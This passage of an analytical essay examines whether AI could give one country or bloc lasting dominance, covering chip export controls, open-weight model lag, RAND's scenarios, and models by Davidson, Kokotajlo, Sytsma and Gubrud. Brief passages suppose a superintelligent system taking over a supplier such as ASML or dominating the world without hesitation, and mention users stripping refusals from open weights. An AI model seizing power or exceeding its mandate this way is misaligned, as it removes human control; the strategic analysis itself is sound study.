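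The smaller actor could also rent computers if their owner agreed. Segal notes that technology companies could cut weaker states off from computing power or models in a dispute over taxes or content rules. The European Union, India, Japan and other "middle powers" hope to avoid being cut off by specialising in some part of the supply chain, and to gain as much from using AI widely as others gain from inventing it. Segal thinks this may prove unrealistic if new models keep needing huge amounts of capital and energy.

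### Deliberate limits

This concentration is partly due to policy. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, which affects how large a model Chinese companies can train and how many copies they can run. It can't do this alone, because allies such as Japan and South Korea control parts of the supply chain. HotHardware reported in August 2026 that Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was assuming no data-centre revenue from China in its next quarter.

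Export controls on chips have not stopped Chinese companies from following closely. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026, almost six months after GPT-5, and scored less than two points below it on Epoch's index. Epoch's estimates imply that GPT-5 took about eleven times as much computing power to train, though Epoch calls its GPT-5 figure speculative. Followers can save effort by learning from published research or by "distillation", which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Export controls seem better at limiting how much AI a country can use than at keeping its best model far behind.

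A developer can also release a model to the public but decide who may use its most dangerous abilities. On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities in its own safety framework, and it began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities, though OpenAI plans to widen access through a programme called Daybreak.

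That restriction can matter only until open-weight models catch up. If they stay six to seven months behind on cyber tasks, one will match Astra around March or April 2027, and its users will be able to remove any refusals. AISI describes this lag as time for defenders to prepare. The lag could be longer if Astra is an unusually large jump, or if developers trying to catch up depend on distillation and can't get the answers they would need to copy. It could be shorter if someone stole the full model.

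So far, governments mainly oversee models whose owners can still restrict them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a voluntary White House framework that covers the cyber risks of certain closed models and reportedly leaves out open ones.

Control over access also makes the developer powerful, but its own government can push back. Segal describes a dispute in late 2025 and early 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes Claude, over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk even while US forces were using Claude in operations in Iran. Neither side had a settled right to decide how the model could be used.

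### Why nuclear weapons spread so slowly

Other dangerous technologies have spread much more slowly than AI. More than eighty years after the first nuclear test, only nine countries have nuclear weapons. In the 1960s, especially after China's first test, it seemed possible that many more would soon build them (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*).

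Few countries have nuclear weapons, in large part because the material is scarce. The basic physics of a bomb has been public for decades, but building one also requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that produce them are expensive and hard to hide. A 1946 plan to put atomic energy under international control failed, but later agreements followed. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build any and accept inspections. Alliances have also reduced demand, since a country under American protection has less need for its own bomb and risks losing that protection if it builds one. In the 1970s the United States used this leverage to press South Korea to abandon its nuclear weapons programme.

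AI chips are the nearest counterpart to enriched uranium, because few factories can make the best ones. But companies sell these chips in huge numbers for ordinary business, so controls on them restrict far more trade than controls on bomb material. A few dozen nuclear weapons may be enough to deter a rival with thousands, but a country with a few hundred AI chips can't match a rival's research programme. AI models have spread faster than nuclear weapons did, but for large projects they have done much less to equalise the countries that have them.

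Inspection could work for the largest data centres, because a site that uses as much power as a city is hard to conceal. It would do little to control smaller clusters or model files already in circulation. A leading state can also offer allies access to its models and computers in return for not building their own. Those allies then depend on continued access, much as they depend on a nuclear guarantee.

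Atomically precise manufacturing (APM) would be harder to control once an unrestricted nanofactory existed. Until then, progress depends on rare skills and on equipment such as microscopes that work close to absolute zero, so export controls might limit its spread. A nanofactory that could copy itself from common elements would leave no scarce material to control, and inspectors would have to search for machines that could fit on a desk. Alliances might still reduce the demand for weapons, but they couldn't reverse the spread of machines that people had already copied.

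Differences in hardware would also matter less. At Drexler's doubling time of just under three hours, having a thousand times as many factories would give one side a head start of about 28 hours. This would hold until one side ran short of land, energy or materials. Lasting differences would come from those shortages and from any restrictions that still worked in every copy.

### RAND's eight futures

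Pavel and colleagues at RAND, an American think tank, describe how the balance of power might depend on how widely artificial general intelligence (AGI) spreads. They define AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. They drew up eight scenarios, chosen for the size of their effects rather than their likelihood, and revised them after 26 interviews.

| Who gains | Several actors develop AGI | One actor leads |
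|---|---|---|
| The United States | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| US adversaries | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage (China) |
| Neither | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Nobody, because development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing (war) |

Several actors can have the technology without access being wide. In the coalition scenario, the United States and its allies gain partly by denying chips to their rivals. In Cold War 2, AGI stays so expensive that only large companies and states can build it, and China roughly catches up with the United States. In The Corked Bottle, an accident leads to a treaty, after which both countries secretly continue development more slowly.

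Only the Wild Frontier scenario has fully wide access. In it, advanced chips are easy to get, and powerful models spread because their makers publish them, thieves steal them, or they turn out to be cheap to build. States lose power to companies, criminals and political radicals. The evidence up to late 2026 supports part of this scenario. Capable models do spread within months, but the chips to run them in large numbers remain concentrated.

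The New '90s scenario requires a larger lead than anyone has measured so far. In it, other countries create AGI more than a year after the United States and are years behind in applying it. The half-year lag in open models is well short of that first gap, but a shortage of chips could still put other countries years behind in applying AGI. Even then, the result might not be a singleton. In the actual 1990s, the United States was far stronger than any other country, but it could not have forced Russia to give up its nuclear weapons.

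Pavel and colleagues also leave open how much being first is worth. They suggest that a fast follower might get most of the benefits of AGI, but that a follower without enough computing power might never catch up.

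## Could a leader turn a head start into lasting dominance?

If followers can never catch up, the leader may eventually be able to dictate to everyone else. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough for complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. He thought the first project to build an AI far more capable than any human might gain one, depending on how its lead compared with the time AI took to get from roughly human ability to that level. If this transition took a few days, a project three months ahead could complete it before its nearest rival had started. If it took decades, several projects would probably be going through it at once. A transition lasting months or years might produce either result.

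The leader would also have to use its advantage. Bostrom compared such a leader to the United States between 1945 and 1949, when no other country had nuclear weapons. In theory, the US government could have threatened to destroy any rival programme, or traded its arsenal for a strong world government. It made no such threat, and talks on international control failed. Human leaders may hold back because they dislike risk, can't agree among themselves or don't know how strong they are. Bostrom thought a superintelligent machine would have fewer reasons to hesitate.

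### What a few months could be worth

A common objection is that no project would get far enough ahead. Projects leak ideas, sell products that others can study, and lose staff to competitors, so the runner-up is usually close behind. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied in 2019 that a modest lead might be enough even if progress came gradually, without sudden jumps. His point was that a faster pace of progress makes each month of lead worth more. If technology advances s times as fast as usual, a lead of L years is worth

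E = sL

years of ordinary progress. At the usual pace, a lead of half a year is worth half a year. At a hundred times that pace it is worth 50 years, roughly the difference between the armies of 1940 and 1990. Kokotajlo thinks that over the past century a lead of 20 years in military technology, or perhaps 40, was enough for a small country to beat a large one.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* illustrates such a lead with the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq's army was the world's fourth largest and had had plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had roughly equal numbers but was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, with guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. It won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and over 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner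 expected superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so that a lead of one to three years would be just as decisive.

The Gulf War is good evidence that better weapons can win a battle against equal numbers, but weaker evidence that they can secure domination. The ground war followed more than five weeks of bombing, Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition freed Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power for another twelve years. Aschenbrenner predicted that superintelligence would overcome nuclear deterrents too, by finding submarines, sabotaging launchers with tiny drones and building thousands of interceptors for every missile, but the Gulf War doesn't support that prediction.

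Kokotajlo's formula also assumes that followers keep copying at the old pace while the leader speeds up. If their copying speeds up too, the lead is worth less than E.

### When a bigger economy grows faster

A leader might gain lasting dominance through economic growth alone, without fighting. Tom Davidson explores this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay he describes as speculative. In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same exponential rate, one that starts eight times as large stays eight times as large.

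Davidson thinks AGI could change this, once it and robots can do both mental and physical work. A country could then spend its output on making more workers, who would produce more output, which would pay for more workers. The growth rate itself would rise as the economy grew. He illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the size of the economy at the start, t is time and k sets the pace. Under this equation an economy grows at a rate of kY, so doubling its size also doubles its growth rate. Suppose k is 0.01 and two countries start with economies of size 2 and 1.

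| Year | Leader's size | Follower's size | Leader's growth rate | Follower's growth rate | Ratio of sizes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 2% | 1.0% | 2 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 1.25 | 3.3% | 1.3% | 2.7 |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 10% | 1.7% | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 100% | 2.0% | 51 |

The follower reaches size 2, where the leader began, in year 50. The equation gives the leader an infinite economy in that same year, so it must stop being accurate before then. Both countries follow the same curve, 50 years apart, and a 50-year lead produces a much larger gap in size on the steep part of the curve than on the flat part.

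The argument doesn't need near-infinite growth. Davidson considers a leader whose economy is 50 per cent larger than the follower's. At today's growth rate of about 3 per cent a year, the leader is 14 years ahead. If both economies later reach a stage where output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead amounts to seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large as the follower's. He thinks output might double in weeks at the limits of technology. He also acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth very much, and without that acceleration the argument fails.

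### Trade and self-sufficiency

The argument so far assumes that the two countries neither trade nor learn from each other. Davidson argues that if countries trade, the size of their trading bloc determines their growth. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if all the other countries traded with one another, they would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world without trading with it.

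Davidson finds it plausible that AI could take the United States past half of world output. Britain's share rose from 1 to 8 per cent between 1500 and 1900, and a similar eightfold gain relative to everyone else would give the United States about 72 per cent. The comparison is weak because Britain's rise took four centuries and started from a tiny share, and even in 1900 Britain produced less than a tenth of the world's output.

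A bloc could reach a majority of world output sooner than a single country could. On Davidson's rounded figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about 50.5 per cent. The bloc would lose its majority if even Australia left, so each member would have a good deal of bargaining power while the bloc's share stayed near half.

Another difficulty is that no country can make everything it needs. The most advanced chips depend on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML, and the United States would need to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could replace them. Davidson argues that a leader with more than half of world output could cut its trade ties gradually or accept a temporary loss. If breaking off trade reduced everyone's output to a third of its previous level, the leader would still have more than half of what remained.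 Economies that double every year, or every week, would also recover quickly from such a loss.

This works only if both sides suffer equally. Suppose the leader has 60 per cent of world output, and a break cuts its production to a third but everyone else's only to a half. Each side then produces 20 per cent of the original total, so the leader no longer has a majority. A country that leads in AI but imports its chip-making machines could easily suffer more.

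### Whether followers can copy fast enough

Davidson takes copying more seriously than any other objection. Inventing something is usually harder than reproducing it, which is partly why Japan and later China grew so much faster than the United States for decades. He thinks OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model in 2024 made similar systems much easier to build, just by showing that letting a model compute for longer improved its answers. Rivals can also train on the output of any model a company sells, and take apart any robot or chip they can buy.

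In the table above, the leader grows faster because its larger economy makes more improvements of its own. This would change if followers copied well. If every improvement reached both countries at once, both would grow at a rate set by their combined output, and the ratio between their economies would stay at 2. If copying were also cheaper than inventing, the follower would grow faster and the ratio would fall.

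Trade would make the copying hard to stop. AI would give the United States abundant mental labour, but most of the world's factories, machines and manual workers are elsewhere. Davidson imagines American AI systems telling German workers how to build new kinds of robot in German factories. If several American companies compete to sell this advice, the Germans may keep most of the profit. Either way, both the first robots and the robots they build would start out in Germany.

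To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that are profitable for companies but reduce the country's share of future output. A ban would also make everyone poorer, including Americans, many of whom would dislike excluding friendly democracies. Davidson concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks a bloc of American allies trying to leave authoritarian countries behind is most likely to make that effort, perhaps by extending today's controls on chips. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also attempt it.

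Kokotajlo thinks this greatly overestimates copying. If China were advancing at a hundred times the normal pace, American engineers would still need months to take apart a Chinese product and learn to make it, and by then the product would be obsolete. Spies would also have less to steal once AI systems did the secret work, because no human would know the important details. Davidson replied that the copiers would have AI too, and that copying is just inventing with extra clues, so copying should speed up at least as much as inventing.

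Kokotajlo was imagining followers with no AI comparable to the leader's, while Davidson was imagining followers who bought it from American companies or used a Chinese version that was six months behind. Davidson then conceded that, if AI were rapidly improving itself, a six-month lead might be worth having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast, and that followers might well be too slow to catch up by copying. But he expects this rapid software progress to run out eventually. Followers would then get AI about as good as the leader's, and they could still catch up if the new industries took years to build.

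Their disagreement therefore depends on how much the leader can build before its lead in AI ends. In his Forethought essay, Davidson estimates this for a single company. The world's productive capital, meaning its factories, machines and infrastructure, is worth about $400 trillion. A company that started with $1 trillion would need nine doublings to exceed that total, so with a nine-month lead its capital would have to double every month. Davidson first guessed that soon after AGI, capital would take about a year to double. He later found doubling times of a few months more plausible, but he would still bet against the company. If it started with $250 billion and had a six-month lead, which he then considered more likely, monthly doubling would produce only $16 trillion, or 4 per cent of the world's capital, unless the doublings kept getting faster.

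Atomically precise manufacturing would change this calculation more than any plausible difference in AI. At Eric Drexler's doubling time of just under three hours, nine doublings would take about 25 hours if materials and energy lasted. Kokotajlo puts the chance that superintelligent AI could design and build machines of roughly this kind within three months at between 5 and 50 per cent, and Davidson agrees that it is above 5 per cent. If they are right, the slow progress of today's laboratories is a poor guide to how much time followers would have.

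Existing companies might also limit the leader. ASML could demand a large share of the profits for working with the leading AI company, or wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo expects a superintelligent system to get around this by hiring away ASML's staff, buying from its suppliers or taking over the company. Davidson thinks that even with the suppliers' help, replacing ASML's factories would take many months.

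### Would a winning coalition split?

A bloc with just over half of world output could also split from within. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, nothing stops 26 of the 51 from doing the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this might refuse to join.

Davidson doubts that this would save the 49. A bloc united by an ideology, such as democracy, might not expect a smaller faction to find an equally good reason to leave. A single country can use its government to keep its regions together. Members of a bloc might also use AI to make binding promises to each other, though he finds this less convincing. His first argument seems to depend on a strong shared ideology, since allies willing to abandon half the world for an advantage would have some reason to worry about each other.

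### Energy from space

A country might also pull ahead by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever collected the rest would control far more energy than all the countries on Earth combined.

Claiming resources in space could make a temporary lead permanent. Suppose a country produces 90 per cent of world output because its technology is better. When technology approaches its limits, the leader has little left to invent, the others catch up, and its share falls. But if it has claimed 90 per cent of the solar system's energy by then, it keeps that share even after everyone has the same technology.

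The other possibility is that a country with, say, 60 per cent of world output takes nearly everything because it gets there first. Davidson leaves this open. Other countries would see what was at stake and might insist on a share in proportion to their economies, which would leave the balance unchanged. The leader might get them to accept less by promising to respect their sovereignty, if it could make the promise believable.

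Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, objected that economic size isn't enough for domination in any case. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot dictate to either, because both could respond with nuclear weapons. Before nuclear weapons, a larger economy could eventually overwhelm a smaller one by producing more arms, but a country whose nuclear forces can survive an attack and retaliate doesn't have to match its rival's production.

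Davidson accepted that he had overlooked this and gave two answers. First, a country that controlled nearly everything in space would decide almost all of humanity's long-run future, even if Russia and North Korea remained independent on Earth. Second, a country with so large an economic lead would probably find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear weapons at some point. The first answer changes what winning means, because a United States that owned the solar system but couldn't give orders to Moscow would be extraordinarily powerful but not yet a singleton. The second may well be true, but then domination depends on a military breakthrough, and rivals who saw it coming would have a reason to attack first.

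### The RAND model of a widening gap

Davidson's equation contains one kind of feedback, in which an economy's size affects its growth. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) models several kinds at once. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a state of competition in which these feedbacks widen the gap between leader and follower until the follower has no realistic way to close it in time.

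The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them. The technology gap (x) is the difference in how good their AI is. The deployment gap (z) is the difference in how widely they use it, and the hardware gap (h) is the difference in how much computing equipment they have to run it on. There is also a gap in ordinary capital (c), such as factories and roads. All the gaps are logarithms of ratios, so zero means equality. After the initial head start has faded, they change as follows:

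dx/dt = λ₁x + βu

dz/dt = λ₂z + ρx − τ·max(0, z − h)

dh/dt = λ₃h + μy

y = 0.3c + 0.7(x + u)

Here y is the gap in income per person, and u is the smaller of z and h, because nobody can run more AI than their hardware allows. Each λ measures how a gap affects its own growth. If a λ is negative, the gap tends to close, because followers copy or catch up. If λ₁ is positive, the leader's better AI helps it improve its AI even faster, and this outweighs copying.

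The other terms link the gaps. Wider use of AI produces experience that improves the technology (β), and better technology encourages wider use (ρ). Higher income pays for more hardware (μ), while τ holds back a leader that tries to deploy more AI than it can run.

When hardware is plentiful, the gaps close only if both of these conditions hold:

λ₁ + λ₂ < 0 and λ₁λ₂ > βρ

Suppose λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, so that each gap on its own would shrink by about a fifth a year. Their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is 0.01, which is below 0.04, and the gaps close. If β and ρ are both 0.9, as in one of Sytsma's illustrations, βρ is 0.81 and the gaps widen. Because the gaps are logarithms, the ratios between leader and rival grow even faster. Provided hardware kept up, a leader with 1.5 times its rival's level of both technology and deployment would have about 2.3 times the rival's level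 after a year, 5 times after two and 27 times after three.

The leader pulls away whether or not AI improves itself, since λ₁ is negative in both cases. This happens because the leader learns from using AI faster than the follower can copy what it has learned.

A shortage of hardware slows the leader down but may not save the follower. The gaps can still widen if

βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ)

In that case, the leader spends its extra income on hardware to run more AI. The experience it gains improves its technology, which raises its income again. The shortage then protects the leader, because the poorer bloc can't afford to build as much. Slow investment in ordinary capital delays the widening of the gap but doesn't prevent it.

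### What 4,000 simulations found

Nobody knows the right values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges.

| Symbol | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---:|
| λ₁ | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λ₂ | The same for the deployment gap | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ₃ | The same for the hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much using AI improves it | 0 to 1 |
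| ρ | How much better AI encourages its use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How tightly a hardware shortage limits use | 0.1 to 0.9 |

Sytsma based the deployment range on the spread of smartphones and the hardware range on the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres. He had no evidence on which to base the ranges for β and ρ. The upper limit for λ₁ combines estimates of how far AI could speed up software research with his assumption that the leader would keep a quarter of the gain after others copied it.

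He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and let capital adjust either fast or slowly. The shortest and longest head starts had these results after 20 years:

| Head start | Capital | Gap tends to close | Gap widens, but to less than 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
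| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |

Almost four-fifths of the runs diverged, whatever the length of the head start. A longer head start mostly widened the final gap. But "diverged" covers very different outcomes. In the runs that stayed below 100-fold, the leader's income was on average only about 30 per cent higher than the follower's after 20 years, which most people wouldn't call dominance.

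These percentages are not probabilities that a real leader would win, because they depend on the range Sytsma chose for λ₁. λ₂ is always negative, so any positive λ₁ puts their product below βρ and makes the run diverge. Sytsma drew λ₁ evenly from a range that is five-eighths positive, so about five-eighths of the runs had to diverge regardless of the other values.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λ₁. Another 80 got there mainly by reinvesting income in hardware, and only two through the loop between deployment and learning alone. About 2,500 runs would have had a positive λ₁ and 1,500 a negative one, so roughly 78 per cent of the positive runs reached a 100-fold gap, compared with only 5 or 6 per cent of the negative ones. The positive runs also got there sooner, in about ten years on average. In this model, therefore, whether the leader's technology feeds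 on itself faster than others can copy it matters far more than whether the head start lasts three months or two years.

Sytsma then let the follower respond once the leader's income reached five times its own. In one set of runs, the follower restricted the leader's access to chips and supply chains, a policy Sytsma calls full-stack denial. In another, the follower tried to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

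| Response | Avoided a 100-fold gap, λ₁ positive | Avoided a 100-fold gap, λ₁ not positive |
|---|---:|---:|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong market exclusion | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Acting earlier helped most where AI was improving itself. In those cases, strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if the follower started early, and its success rate fell quickly as the follower waited. Sytsma concludes that timing matters more than force. That seems right for self-improving AI, but where λ₁ was negative, strong denial worked almost equally well across a range of early start times and succeeded three times as often as weak denial.

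The poor results against self-improving AI also reflect how small the response was. Medium denial lowered λ₁ by only 0.04, while λ₁ could be as high as 0.5. A follower that could do more would succeed more often, but it would need something to withhold. Today, restrictions on rivals' chips come mainly from the leading AI power. Countries such as the Netherlands and Taiwan are exceptions because their companies supply everyone.

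Several other assumptions affect the results. Sytsma assumes that AI can do any job a human can, though he shows that relaxing this doesn't necessarily prevent divergence. He also assumes that AI stays under its owners' control, and he leaves out war, alliances and most trade. He assumes that copying doesn't get easier as the gap grows, and notes that if it did, the gap could settle at a very large but finite size. The model also leaves out population. A country of 10 million people with 100 times the income per person of a bloc of a billion would only match the bloc's total output.

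A decisive economic advantage could lead to a singleton but is not itself one. Sytsma doesn't claim that it lets the leader coerce anyone or that it lasts forever.

### Equal technology with unequal hardware

In both models, copying is the most direct obstacle to a leader pulling away. In Davidson's model, the leader has to stop others from copying to have any chance of dominance, and in Sytsma's, fast enough copying makes λ₁ negative. Wide access to a technology is nearly the most extreme form of copying, so it makes dominance through growth much less likely. Growth is more likely to produce a singleton when one country or bloc keeps a technology to itself.

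Access to the same AI is not enough, though, if one side can run far more of it. A simplified version of Sytsma's hardware equation shows what else has to be true. Suppose that both blocs have identical AI and use all the hardware they have, and that capital adjusts quickly. The technology gap is then zero, the income gap equals the hardware gap, and

dh/dt = (λ₃ + μ)h

Suppose two blocs have the same AI throughout, but the leader begins with ten times as much hardware and μ is 0.05. If the follower can buy chips and build data centres freely, λ₃ might be −0.2, and after 20 years the leader would have about 1.1 times as much hardware as the follower. If export controls or a chip shortage stopped the follower from catching up at all, λ₃ would be zero, and the leader would have more than 500 times as much after the same period.

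Within the ranges Sytsma chose, λ₃ + μ is never positive, so in this simplified version equal technology would always prevent a hardware gap from growing. This result depends on his assumption that hardware gaps close by themselves at 10 per cent a year or more. He based that rate on construction times and did not account for governments trying to keep chips from their rivals. Open-weight models that trail the best closed ones by about half a year do much to keep the technology gap small, but they don't make chips and electricity less concentrated. A leader that couldn't keep its models to itself would have the best chance of staying ahead by holding more of both.

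Unrestricted nanofactories would remove much of this difference. To stay dominant, a leader would then need lasting control of something nanofactories couldn't make, such as the Sun's energy, which it could claim before others did.

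## Would rivals with equal technology keep the peace?

If no power can stay ahead, several will end up with much the same technology. Mark Gubrud argued in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) that this would be dangerous. The United States and the Soviet Union were roughly equal for decades without fighting each other directly. Gubrud thought nuclear weapons had produced a stalemate, but that self-copying factories would make a confrontation between rough equals unstable.

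Gubrud expected rough equality because a large lead would be expensive. Once atomically precise manufacturing (APM) seemed about five years away, the United States, Japan and Europe would start to race for it, and countries such as Russia, China and India would join them. Even an enormous programme would gain a lead of a few years at most. The leader could use those years to impose a world order in which no competitor could arise, but Gubrud doubted it would. Nuclear weapons would still deter it for some time, and he thought democratic leaders would recoil from an unprovoked attack even on a large country that had lost its nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, the leader's rivals would be hurrying to catch up.

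### Arms races and crises

Cold War strategists asked two questions about any military balance. The first was whether a country could gain much by building weapons faster than its rival. If each side already has enough well-protected warheads to destroy the other, another thousand would add little, and the balance has arms-race stability. If a sudden buildup would bring an advantage, both sides have to keep racing or risk falling behind.

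The second question was whether a country could gain much by moving first once war looked likely. An enemy has more reason to strike first at bombers parked on open airfields, which it can destroy before they take off, than at submarines hidden in the ocean. A balance has crisis stability if neither side gains from mobilising, seizing territory or attacking before the other does. It has first-strike instability if the first attacker would gain so much that both sides feel pressed to strike.

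A new technology can fail both tests at first. Gubrud points to the thirteen years between the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 and the Cuban missile crisis. Towards the end of that period, long-range missiles cut the warning of an attack to minutes, so American planners had to assume that their bombers might be destroyed before takeoff. Relations became steadier once both governments accepted that neither could win a nuclear war. Gubrud feared that APM would bring such changes too quickly for governments to adjust to one before the next arrived.

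### What an hour's delay would cost

The case for an unstable arms race rests on the same doubling arithmetic as the head start in Hanson's last scenario, except that both sides now have the technology. Suppose two countries have equal technology and the same number of self-copying factories, and one starts expanding later than the other by a delay d. While both are growing, the first country's advantage is

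force ratio = 2^(d/T)

where T is the replication time. Gubrud thought T might be as short as 15 minutes in a mature system. An hour's delay is then four lost doublings, and the late starter faces odds of 16 to 1. If T is six months, a whole month's delay gives odds of only about 1.12 to 1.

| Replication time | Ratio after 1 hour's delay | Ratio after 1 day's delay | Ratio after 1 month's delay | Delay that gives a ratio of 1.5 |
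|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 minutes | 16 | Beyond material limits | Beyond material limits | 9 minutes |
| 10,000 seconds (Drexler's figure) | 1.3 | 400 | Beyond material limits | 98 minutes |
| 1 month | 1.00 | 1.02 | 2 | 18 days |
| 6 months | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 3½ months |

The last column shows how long a government could take to notice a rival's build-up, decide what to do and start its own. In three and a half months, it could spy on the rival, debate its response in cabinet and talk to the other government. None of this is possible in nine minutes, so a government that feared such a rival would want to start its own build-up early or let machines make the decision.

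The advantage is temporary because both countries eventually run out of materials or energy. Suppose each has enough for about a million factories, T is 15 minutes, and one country starts an hour after the other.

| Hours since the first country started | First country's factories | Second country's factories | Ratio |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 256 | 16 |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 65,536 | 16 |
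| 5½ | 1,048,576 | 262,144 | 4 |
| 6 | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 1 |

Once both countries have built as many factories as their resources allow, the ratio of their factories equals the ratio of their resources. If the first country had twice as much material and energy, it would keep a 2-to-1 advantage, however late the second started.

So very fast replication gives the early starter a huge advantage but little time to use it. In this example, the early starter would have about five hours to make weapons, move them into position and win. A replication time of a few hours might be more dangerous. At Drexler's figure, twenty doublings take about 56 hours, so a country that started a day early would keep its 400 to 1 advantage for more than a day. It could use that time to destroy the other country's factories, or to seize materials at sea or in space that would raise its own limit.

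Existing weapons would reduce the danger. If both countries already had 10,000 comparable weapons, the first few doublings from a single factory would hardly change the balance. This is partly why Gubrud thought that countries with this technology could not keep the peace with few weapons unless inspections were strict and very intrusive. Each could build more weapons overnight, and each would know that the other could too.

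Kosal (2014) was sceptical of such factories. In *Military Applications of Nanotechnology*, a report for a US Defense Department programme, she associated self-replicating assemblers with the popular hyperbole of the 1980s and 1990s. She added that the new class of nanotechnology weapons some people had predicted "remains to be realized".

Gubrud thought advanced AI could create the same problem without APM, since a fully automated system of mines and factories can in principle copy itself. But he acknowledged that ordinary manufacturing would do so much more slowly. Tom Davidson estimates that an economy run by AI and robots would double every year, or perhaps every few months, which puts it near the bottom of the first table. At that pace a rival has time to respond, so the replication argument alone gives no strong reason to expect war.

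### Forces in close contact

If both sides have built as much as they can, neither can gain much by building faster, so the arms race is less urgent. But they now have enormous forces close together. Gubrud thought the danger of a first strike would be greatest in territory nobody owns, above all at sea and in space.

The oceans had a calming effect during the Cold War because missile submarines could hide in them and survive a surprise attack. APM could fill the oceans with tiny sensors and weapons, so nothing as large as a submarine could hide. Machines from both sides would be mixed throughout the water. The oceans hold about 1.3 billion cubic kilometres of water, so 1.3 billion devices would be roughly a kilometre apart, and a thousand times as many would be about 100 metres apart. As the number of devices grew, weapons would have less distance to travel to reach a target.

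An attacker could send its forces a coded order to fire everywhere at the same instant. The victim's machines might be programmed to fire back automatically, but a warning can't travel faster than light, and each machine needs time to receive and process it. Many would be destroyed before they could respond. The faster the strike, the more the attacker gains by going first. The problem is worse in orbit, because weapons such as lasers could strike at the speed of light.

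Land borders would be somewhat safer. Faster missiles would cut the warning time, but a country could not shorten the distance to its neighbour's main forces by building more missiles. Distant settlements in space might eventually be beyond the reach of any single surprise attack. This did little to reassure Gubrud, who expected countries to fight over ownership of space long before anyone lived that far away.

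This part of his argument doesn't depend on machines replicating in 15 minutes, since even slow factories could eventually fill the oceans with them. It does assume that rivals would let their forces mix. If they kept their forces apart, by agreement or by habit, a surprise attack would take longer and achieve less. But he expected skirmishes to begin early, as each side tried to capture and study the other's machines.

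### Could nuclear weapons still keep the peace?

Nuclear weapons can protect a country that has fallen behind in production, but Gubrud thought APM could gradually take that protection away. Self-copying machines could dig deep shelters for an entire population, perhaps within days, and build interceptors in almost any number. Devices the size of insects could slip into another country and disable its missiles at a chosen moment. If that country found them, it might not know whether they were there for ordinary spying or were the first stage of an attack.

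He also thought a threatened country could respond by building many more nuclear weapons. The world had made about 125,000 nuclear explosives since 1945, and he thought the United States could build hundreds of thousands with ordinary industry if it felt it had to. With APM, either side could have millions, including some designed to contaminate whole regions with radiation, which may damage tiny machines more easily than large ones. Nuclear deterrence would then last longer, but if it failed, the war would be far worse.

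Almost all his plans for disarming a nuclear power assume that one side is far ahead and the other has done nothing. He points this out himself and considers such a lead implausible. Nuclear weapons could therefore keep deterring equally advanced rivals for a long time, which weakens his claim that deterrence will become obsolete. His better argument is that a government unable to rule out a rival's breakthrough has to prepare for one, and its preparations will look threatening to the rival.

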